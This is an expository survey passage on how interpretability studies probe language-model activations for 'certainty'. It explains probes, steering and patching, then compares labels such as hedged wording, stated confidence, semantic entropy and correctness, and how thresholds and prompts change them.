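# Certainty as a represented feature in language models: how probing experiments define it and whether it is separate from sentiment

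## What it means for a model to represent certainty

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program then picks one token, appends it to the passage and repeats the step. To get from the input to these probabilities, the model computes many intermediate values, called activations. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out what information a model works with. They have looked for certainty, among other properties, by asking whether the activations differ consistently between cases where something is certain and cases where it is doubtful. Their interest is partly practical, because models often give false answers in a confident tone, and an internal signal of doubt could help to catch those answers.

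### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each token position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give its update at layer ℓ, apart from a rescaling step, as:

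h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs at that position.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to illustrate how information flows through a model. The model predicts the next token only from the last layer's vector at "in", so information from "New" and "Orleans" can affect the prediction only if it reaches that position first.

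A model has one residual-stream vector for each layer and token position, so anyone claiming that it represents certainty has to specify which vectors they mean. In practice, researchers try many layers and a few promising positions, such as the last token of a question. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the layer 15 vector at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, because earlier tests had shown that the vectors around that mark influence whether the model judges the statement to be true.

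### From activations to a direction

Suppose a researcher has labelled a thousand questions as certain or uncertain, by whatever criterion, and has recorded the vector h for each at one layer and position. A linear probe predicts the label from h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, b is a constant, and the function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as well as possible. The weights w have as many entries as h, so they define a direction in activation space. Moving h along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w does not change p. When the label is a number, the researcher drops σ and fits an ordinary regression.

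The difference in means yields a direction without any training:

d = (mean of h over certain examples) − (mean of h over uncertain examples)

The product d · h then serves as a score for new examples.

The two methods can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a second property, such as topic, varies independently of the label but along a direction that is not at right angles to the one of interest. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, then tilts w to cancel the interference from topic. The probe sorts the examples well, but w no longer points along the property of interest, whereas the difference in means still does. In their experiments, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but changing the model's activations along the difference-in-means directions had a stronger effect on its output.

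Three measures recur in this literature. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. R squared is the share of the variation in a numerical label that the predictions account for. Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

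### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a direction d to the residual stream activation h while the model runs, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. If adding a supposed certainty direction makes answers more assertive and subtracting it makes them more hedged, the direction influences that behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may act on several features at once, or affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

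In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of a model's computation and measure how its behaviour changes. They may set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or delete a single direction by subtracting from h its projection onto that direction. A large effect shows that the behaviour depended on the removed part. A missing effect is harder to interpret, because transformers contain backup components that take over when others fail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

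Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". If it does, that activation carries information about the landmark that the answer depends on. The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying them the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them.

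Patching a single direction instead of a whole vector can produce misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a direction can combine two unrelated parts: one that differs between the inputs but affects nothing downstream, and one that affects the output but normally carries no information about that difference. Patching the combined direction changes the answer even though the model never used that direction to produce it.

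### Features and circuits

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections that pass information between them. Circuits write information along these directions and read it from them.

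Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between a direction and a circuit with an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron responds to the combination and raises the probability of "Prize". The copied information is in the residual stream and could be found there as a direction. The circuit consists of the head, the neuron and the path between them.

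Evidence about how a model represents a property does not settle which circuit computes it, or the reverse. If a certainty direction and a sentiment direction were at right angles, the model would be storing the two properties separately, but the same attention heads might still write both. The model may also encode the same concept elsewhere in another form, so one successful direction may not capture all of it. Establishing a circuit takes several interventions that agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, requires that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit preserve it, and the effect carry over to new examples.

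### When a property counts as represented

In machine learning, people often call any activation vector a "representation", which makes it trivially true that models represent things. Philosophers use a stricter notion. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein, writing about belief, require accuracy, coherence across logically related sentences, uniformity across subject areas, and use. They consider Harding's error condition redundant for their purposes because a test of use already includes switching the representation to the wrong value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits that condition.

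For certainty, these proposals reduce to three standards. A probe must be able to decode certainty from the model's activations. The same probe must also work on data that differ in topic and form from its training data. Finally, the model must use the information, which only an intervention can show.

Most published probing results meet the first of these standards, which is the weakest. It is weak partly because a probe can succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be identifying the individual word. The risk is clear for certainty, because hedged text contains words like "maybe", and a probe that detects those words will look like a probe for doubt.

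Another reason is that some information is available in any network that receives the text, trained or not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment that trained linear probes on BERT, an early transformer, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but a significance test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. A random network still preserves information about which words it received, and the words alone reveal much about a review's sentiment. A fair test therefore compares a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a randomised model, or on a control task with randomly assigned labels, and counts only the margin above that baseline.

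A model may also encode information that has no effect on its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for certainty in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, and trained probes to decode whether its answer was correct and how much confidence it would state. The probes recovered both at token positions where steering and patching had no effect on the stated confidence. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the property may be absent or the model may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

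Requiring probes to transfer to new data addresses part of this problem, and it has already overturned some results. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that earlier researchers had trained to recognise true statements. The probes scored over 80% on common facts, but their training data contained no negations, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test set included sentences with "not". Marks and Tegmark report correlations that could explain this drop. Among statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates strongly with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text (r = 0.85). Among the negated versions the correlation reverses (r = −0.63), because "France" remains the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to recognise probable text would therefore look like a truth probe on the plain sentences and fail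 on the negated ones. This matters for certainty too, because the probability of a text is easy to confuse with the certainty of a claim.

### Five things that "certainty" can mean

All three standards presuppose a label, and researchers have labelled different things as certainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" A model might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The second reply sounds less certain, but tone is only one of five properties that probing studies have measured.

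| Sense | What the label describes | In the case of the question about England |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty in the text | How certain a passage that the model reads presents a claim as being | A web page in the prompt calls Bournemouth "undoubtedly" or "possibly" the 29th largest city |
| Certainty in wording | How assertive or hedged the model's own answer sounds | "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" |
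| Reported confidence | The number or category the model gives when asked how sure it is | "90 out of 100", or "almost certain" |
| Output certainty | How concentrated the model's probabilities or repeated answers are on one token or meaning | Twenty runs all name Bournemouth, or they name nine different cities |
| Chance of being correct | The share of the model's sampled answers that are right | Fourteen of twenty runs name the city that is in fact 29th |

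Whether a model knows the answer to a question depends partly on facts outside the model, so a probe can only estimate it. Researchers call that estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know".

A model can be certain in one of these senses and uncertain in another. If it answers "Bournemouth" on one run, "Swindon" on the next and "Reading" on a third, each time without a hedge, its wording is certain but its output is uncertain. When Ji and colleagues put trivia questions to Meta's Llama 3.1, they found that a large group of its wrong answers combined assertive wording with high variation in meaning across runs. The reverse also occurs when a model replies "I don't know" on every run. It expresses complete uncertainty, but its output counts as highly certain because its answers all agree. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between uncertainty in wording and uncertainty in output was 0.59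 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another.

The confidence a model reports can differ from both the hedging in its answers and the probabilities of its tokens. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, none of the answers contained a hedge, yet the confidence that Gemma reported varied widely from question to question. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together accounted for only 10% of that variation. A model that has learned a common mistake can also name the same wrong city in twenty runs out of twenty, so agreement across runs does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

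Certainty expressed in the text differs more from the other kinds, because it doesn't have to concern the model's own answer. For example, the prompt may contain a page that gives Bournemouth as the definite answer to a question, while the model names another city when asked the same question.

On easy questions, these labels mostly agree. Asked for the capital of France, a model will usually say "Paris" without a hedge, give the same answer on every run, report high confidence and be right. A probe trained mostly on such questions to predict one label could therefore score well by tracking another, and only questions on which the labels disagree would show this.

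## How certainty is turned into a label

To train a probe, a researcher must label every example with a number or a category. People or a second model label the certainty in a text or in an answer's wording by reading it. Labels for other kinds of certainty come from the model under study, based on the confidence it reports, the probabilities it computes, or its answers to the same question over many runs. In each procedure, the choice of prompts, sampling and cut-offs affects which questions count as certain.

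### Rating a text or an answer

To label certainty in the text, researchers ask several people to read a passage and rate how certain its author presents a claim as being. The label is the average of the m ratings:

certainty in the text = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Corpora annotated for hedging and factuality provide such ratings, but averaging them hides disagreement among readers. If half the readers take "the parcel should arrive on Monday" as nearly certain and half take it as a guess, the sentence gets the same score as one that every reader finds moderately certain.

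For the wording of a model's own answer, Ji and colleagues start from a listener. Let C be the question, U the answer and P the claim that the answer makes. Then:

uncertainty in wording = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

If a listener would give the claim about Bournemouth a probability of 0.9 after hearing "Bournemouth" and 0.5 after "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", the two answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.5. In practice, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, directly scores several sampled answers to each question, and the average becomes the question's label. To check these scores, the researchers measured how similar the answers were to typical expressions of doubt, and this similarity correlated highly with the scores.

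Under this formula, a listener who knows that Bournemouth is the wrong city will give the claim a low probability however firmly the model states it, and the judge may do the same. The score measures wording alone only if the judge's knowledge of the subject doesn't affect it. Refusals are also a problem, because "I don't know" makes no claim but still gets a high uncertainty score. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 5.4% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset but 42.8% of those in PopQA, so a probe trained on PopQA could score well by predicting refusal.

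Searching the answer for particular kinds of language takes less work. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) flags hedging and overconfident language separately, with a yes-or-no label for each.

### Asking the model for a number

To turn a model's reported confidence into a label, the only calculation needed is to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a common prompt that requests the model's best guess and, in the same reply, a probability from 0 to 1 that the guess is right.

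The probability a model states can depend little on the answer it accompanies. Kim and Kang inserted other answers after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. The stated probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones taken from other models' mistakes. The probabilities also changed when the researchers spelled a correct answer differently.

### Reading certainty from the output

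The simplest measure of output certainty is p₀, the probability of the most likely token at the start of the answer. Another is p₀ − p₁, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used both in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. Since a reply may open with words such as "The answer is", they wrote a list of such tokens to skip to find where the answer starts.

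A third measure is entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and a higher value means more uncertainty. Entropy and the top-two gap can rank the same cases in opposite orders because, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* points out, the gap can stay large when entropy is moderate. For example, a distribution that gives 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to the second has a gap of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.67. Another that gives 0.6 to the first token and 0.01 to each of forty others has a gap of 0.59 and an entropy of 2.15, so it looks more certain by the gap but less certain by entropy.

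When an answer has several tokens, researchers combine the tokens' probabilities. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. Paraphrases can still make a model look uncertain. If it splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", it looks uncertain at the first token, even though both phrases give the same answer.

Semantic entropy deals with paraphrase by grouping answers by meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question. A second language model then compared them, and two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. If nₖ of the N answers fall into group k, then:

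semantic entropy = −Σ (nₖ/N) ln(nₖ/N)

The value is 0 when all answers mean the same and ln N when all N answers differ, so the maximum for ten answers is 2.30. The label needs no answer key, but it requires many runs per question and depends on how the second model groups the answers.

### Counting correct answers

To estimate the chance of being correct, the researcher grades the sampled answers. With yᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

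chance of being correct = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, as a prediction target in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Later probing studies adopted the idea. The label applies to a question and a model together, unlike the simpler label "this answer is right", which applies to one answer. Both labels depend on the answer key and on the rule for matching answers to it.

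The table below lists the labels. TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and SimpleQA consist of factual questions with short answers. SciQ, BioASQ and GPQA-Diamond cover science, and GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems.

| Sense | Label | Typical datasets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty in the text | Average human rating of how certain the author presents a claim as being | Annotated corpora of hedging and factuality | The average conceals disagreement among readers |
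| Certainty in wording | A judge's score, defined as 1 − Pr(P given U and C) for uncertainty | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA | The judge's own knowledge and refusals can affect the score |
| Reported confidence | The number or category in the model's reply | TriviaQA, SciQ, PopQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K, MATH | The reply changes with the way of asking |
| Output certainty, from tokens | p₀, p₀ − p₁, or an average over the answer's tokens | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, AIME, GPQA-Diamond | Phrasing and text format affect the probabilities |
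| Output certainty, from meanings | Semantic entropy of repeated answers | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ | A consistent mistake counts as certain |
| Chance of being correct | Share of sampled answers that match the key | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, AIME, GPQA-Diamond | The label depends on the answer key and on sampling |

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the question about England's 29th largest city twenty times. Fourteen answers mean Bournemouth, four mean Swindon and two mean Reading. Suppose also that the answer key gives Swindon. The proportions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

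semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

chance of being correct = 4/20 = 0.20

The highest possible entropy for twenty answers is ln 20, or 3.00, so 0.80 indicates fairly high certainty, even though the chance of being correct is low. If the answer key listed Bournemouth instead, that chance would rise to 0.70 but the entropy would still be 0.80, because entropy doesn't depend on which group is right. A probe trained on correctness therefore has to separate two cases that a probe trained on semantic entropy has to treat alike.

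In this example, the token measures agree with the entropy. If each city's name begins with its own token and the sampling follows the model's probabilities, then the top token's probability, p₀, is about 0.7, and the gap between the top two tokens is about 0.5. Grouping the answers by meaning does not determine their wording or the reported confidence.

Even the semantic entropy of these answers depends on the version of the formula. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints one that averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size. With the proportions above, it gives 1.42 instead of 0.80. It can also rank two questions in the opposite order. If eighteen answers agreed and the other two each formed their own group, the greater agreement would lower the weighted entropy to 0.39, but the unweighted version would rise to 2.03.

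The label also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the proportions to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Semantic entropy would drop from 0.80 to 0.35, and the chance of being correct from 0.20 to 0.07, with no change in the model.

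### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be certain and wrong because it learned a false fact. Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors that had a different cause. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in all six runs. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contains small spelling mistakes. The model now got some of the answers wrong, and the researchers measured its certainty in those answers by first-token probability, top-two gap and semantic entropy.

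The researchers counted an answer as certain if it scored above a threshold, which they chose to leave as few wrong answers as possible above it and as few right answers as possible below it. In models from Mistral, Meta and Google with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 10% and 40% of the errors still exceeded the threshold. For example, Mistral's instruction-tuned model correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* when asked plainly. When the question followed the child's introduction, the model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a first-token probability of 0.99.

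Random noise does not explain these cases well, because the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped more than randomly chosen errors did. For the same Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one introduction did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 8%.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the experiment with 56 more natural prompts and found that 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were certain. The share depended heavily on how certainty was measured. For Mistral's base model on Natural Questions, it was 40% by first-token probability, 42% by top-two gap and 20% by semantic entropy. All three measures are supposed to capture output certainty, but using semantic entropy instead of either of the others roughly halves the apparent overconfidence on this dataset.

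Simhi and colleagues establish knowledge with one prompt and measure certainty with another, which limits their conclusion. The model may be unlikely to answer correctly after the child's introduction, in which case the conflict is partly between the two prompts. Some answers may also have been graded wrongly. The researchers removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors for this reason, but at least one doubtful case remained among their examples. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Google's Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness". This was graded as an error, although species richness is the standard term for that number.

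*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* supports the general finding without altering the prompt in this way. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of the cases where the model answered wrongly, and this share grew with model size. The Bournemouth example fits this pattern, since the right city had a fifth of the probability.

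### Certainty about questions and certainty about answers

Token probabilities are the easiest label to collect, and many methods use them to choose between a model's answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, examined what these probabilities measure in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. They collected 660,480 solutions that five models wrote to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

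Their best-performing measure was the logit gap, the log of the most likely token's probability minus the log of the twentieth most likely token's probability. They averaged it over all tokens in a solution to get the solution's score. Within a question, they measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one. Across questions, they measured how often the question with the higher share of correct solutions also had the higher average score. The logit gap scored 0.615 within questions and 0.740 across them, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

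The average is therefore a better indicator of whether a question is easy for the model than of whether a particular solution is right. Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves. When the researchers kept only questions with both correct and incorrect solutions, the score across questions fell to 0.666, and the gap between the two tests was no longer statistically clear for this measure.

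Researchers often test certainty measures by pooling all solutions and computing a single AUROC. This hides the difference between recognising hard questions and telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question, because nearly all the comparisons involve solutions to different questions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, such comparisons made up 99% of the total, and the pooled AUROC for the logit gap was 0.799. A probe trained on pooled correct and incorrect answers can likewise reach a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, yet be of little use for choosing between two answers to the same one.

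Zhou and colleagues also found that the scores depend on what kind of text the model is writing. They sorted tokens by the characters they contain and averaged the logit gap for each group:

| Type of token | Average logit gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 14.6 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 18.5 |
| Mathematical symbols and variables | 19.6 |
| Digits | 23.1 |

A token's position within a word had a similar effect. In two-token words, the average gap was 15.1 for the first token and 21.4 for the second. Once a model has written the first half of a long word, few continuations remain, so high certainty about the second half reflects spelling. A solution full of numbers and long technical terms therefore tends to score as more certain than one in plain prose, whether or not it is correct.

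Dropping the suspect tokens, the later parts of words, improved the measure for some combinations of model and dataset and worsened it for others. Giving the four types of token equal weight improved results on both tests for most models. The first thousand or so tokens of a solution were already informative about the difficulty of the question but hardly distinguished correct from incorrect solutions. Evidence about the individual solution was stronger near the end.

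### How the prompt changes the label

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different ways of asking for confidence yield the same label. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. Each model reported its confidence in three formats:

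- an integer from 0 to 100
- one of five categories, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The researchers decided in advance that if the formats measured one stable property, every pair of formats should have a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between the integer and the category, 0.25 between the category and the choice, and −0.07 between the integer and the choice.

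The integer confidence ratings varied too little to be informative. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 stated a confidence of 90 or more, yet in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering with a probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average. This is positive whenever p is above two thirds, so a model that acted on a stated confidence of 90% would never pass. A probe trained on stated confidence would therefore learn a different target from one trained on the choice to answer or pass. The result does not show which reply was closer to the truth, because models this small may not have understood the scoring rule.

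Good calibration can hide such problems. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. A model could achieve this by reporting its average accuracy every time, but the score would not show which answers were more likely to be right. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, after converting the categories to probabilities and calibrating them. Stated confidence had a smaller calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032). Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

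Calibration can also make labels seem to agree more than they do. The raw stated confidence and the output of Ghosh and colleagues' probes correlated at only 0.09. After the researchers calibrated both signals separately for each model and question set, the correlation over the pooled data rose to 0.83. Most of that increase came from differences in difficulty between the sets, because calibration tended to make both signals high on easy sets and low on hard ones.

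Token probabilities are no less sensitive to the prompt. Using five models and four datasets, Kim and Kang kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its probability. After the bare question, the answers had an average score of 0.15, and the scores distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average score was 0.73 and the AUROC 0.76. Stated confidence, which stayed the same throughout, had an AUROC of 0.70, so the prompt determined whether it or token probability looked like the better guide to correctness. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and little from where the answer began.

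The same activation vector can predict different certainty labels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered predicted both its stated confidence (R² = 0.39) and a calibrated confidence score (R² = 0.58), largely independently of each other.

### Thresholds and discarded cases

Many probing studies turn a continuous label into two classes. Kossen and colleagues split semantic entropy at the value that makes the scores within each class as similar as possible. Ghosh and colleagues split it at the median for each model and question set, so about half the questions are labeled uncertain, however easy or hard the set is.

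The same entropy can therefore fall into different classes in different datasets. When Kossen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the average semantic entropy was 1.84, but it was 0.50 when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The Bournemouth question, at 0.80, would count as certain with a cut-off near 1.84 and as uncertain with one near 0.50.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* sets its certainty threshold where it best separates right from wrong answers, so the label depends on correctness as well as on the model's probabilities. The threshold also depends on the share of wrong answers in the sample. The paper uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers, after finding that the natural proportions, with few errors, gave a lower threshold and more errors labeled certain.

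Some studies leave out the middle of the range. Ji and colleagues built their direction for uncertain wording from only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions. This gives a cleaner contrast, but a direction that separates the extremes well may not order mild and moderate hedges correctly. If refusals dominate the high end, the difference in means will partly reflect the difference between refusing and answering.

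*HACK* likewise treats a question as known if all six answers are right and unknown if none is, and discards the rest. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between, partly because one of the six answers always follows the most likely tokens and the other five use a temperature of 0.5. The small share therefore does not by itself show that models either know a fact or do not. At a temperature of 1, the model answers the Bournemouth question correctly one time in five, but under this procedure the question could never count as known, because its most likely answer is wrong. It would have about a 68% chance of counting as unknown and would otherwise be discarded.

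A probe may separate the classes by a feature of the question that has little to do with certainty. Kossen and colleagues noticed that their probes did very well on BioASQ even in the earliest layers of Llama-2-7B. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible. A probe could get most of the labels right by detecting the form of the question.

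Ghosh and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model's ten answers would vary more than the median. For factual questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.65 within the first two layers in nine of eleven combinations of model and dataset. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the question alone. At the layer where the probe first reached 0.65, it did not beat the word-based classifier in nine of the eleven cases. The early signal may therefore be information about topic and phrasing. In deeper layers, the best probe beat the word-based classifier in all eleven cases, although picking the best of 21 depths favours the probe.

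## Probing certainty in the text a model reads

Linguists rated the certainty of sentences long before researchers looked for certainty in a language model's activations, and their ratings became the first labels for experiments in which the model only has to read a text. Early studies trained whole models to reproduce the ratings. More recent ones compare a model's activations on pairs of sentences, one certain and one doubtful.

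### Event factuality and hedges

Event factuality, which linguists also call speaker commitment, is the degree to which an author presents an event as real. It is often rated from −3 (not factual) to 3 (factual). One news sentence in the FactBank corpus describes helicopters flying over New York to locate people stranded without food. The flying and the stranding score 3, but the locating scores 0 because the sentence doesn't state whether the helicopters found anyone.

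In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) trained BERT to predict such ratings on seven datasets. They adjusted all of BERT's weights instead of fitting a probe to fixed activations, so their results concern what the model can learn from the ratings, not what it represented beforehand. With the best training method for each dataset, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.85 or higher on six of the seven. The correlations were only about 0.6 when they trained the model on four datasets and tested it on two others, which focus on verbs that introduce a clause, such as "believe".

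BERT had learned which phrases usually go with which ratings. It gave every affirmative sentence with "convinced that" a score between 0.7 and 1.9, which suits most of them. But in one sentence the speaker added that he had been mistaken, and people rated the event at −2 while BERT predicted 0.98. BERT had also learned that "I don't think" usually marks a claim as false, so it gave a negative score to a claim inside a question about what somebody else thought, although people rated that claim at 0. A probe can reach high accuracy the same way, and only sentences whose context overrides the usual meaning of a phrase would reveal this.

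Some of BERT's apparent errors on FactBank came from disagreement about the labels. FactBank's trained annotators rated events after "X said that" as neutral, since people can report false things. Untrained readers tend to take such reports as fact, and BERT, whose training data also included their ratings, labeled the events as factual too. These cases made up 44% of its errors.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, tested the common practice of measuring certainty by counting hedges. Trained annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain scientific findings from news stories and abstracts sounded. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of their variation. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses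 strong doubt but contains no hedge from the list Pei and Jurgens used.

The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the ratings of new findings:

| Method | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, randomly sampled findings |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the frequency of each hedge word | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Regression on all words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers | 0.63 | 0.57 |

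The hedge regression failed largely because few findings contained any hedges. SciBERT's figures are averages over five training runs, the best of which reached 0.70. SciBERT scored 0.08 higher than a regression on all words on the full test set and 0.13 higher on the random sample, so individual words carry much of the information that it uses.

Hedges also differ in what they make uncertain. The doubt in "approximately 250 individuals" is about a number, while the doubt in "could possibly cure cancer" is about whether the effect exists. Pei and Jurgens found that sentences expressing doubt about a probability were rated much less certain overall, whereas doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. A probe trained on a mixed list of hedged sentences would not distinguish these kinds of uncertainty.

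Expressions of certainty are no more reliable as labels. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) counted phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose text is part of a widely used training corpus. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People who write "I'm sure it's a simple error" are usually asking for help. Of a hundred sampled uses of "100%", only three expressed complete certainty, while 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". If a model has learned these associations, a probe trained on such phrases may partly detect whether a passage asks for information or gives it.

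### Minimal pairs of modal verbs

In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) argued that research on models' confidence had neglected what activations encode about the language of uncertainty. They wrote that models still struggle to choose expressions that match the strength of the evidence. Other researchers have since reused the paper's test stories to look for uncertainty features.

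A simple way to study this knowledge is to change one modal verb in a sentence. "The scan must show a fracture" and "The scan might show a fracture" have the same topic, length and grammar, so subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's should cancel most of what they have in common. The difference still includes every effect of the swap besides certainty, such as which word the model read and how common that word is in such a sentence.

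In *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) applied the idea to 3,114 pairs and three small models, two Qwen models with about half a billion parameters each and a Llama model with about one billion. Despite the title, the sentences came from a collection of persuasive claims, many about public policy. They replaced a modal verb with a blank and added two options, such as "A) must B) might". The certain version of the prompt ended with the letter A and the uncertain version with B.

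They recorded the residual stream at the last token and averaged the distance between the two versions over all N pairs:

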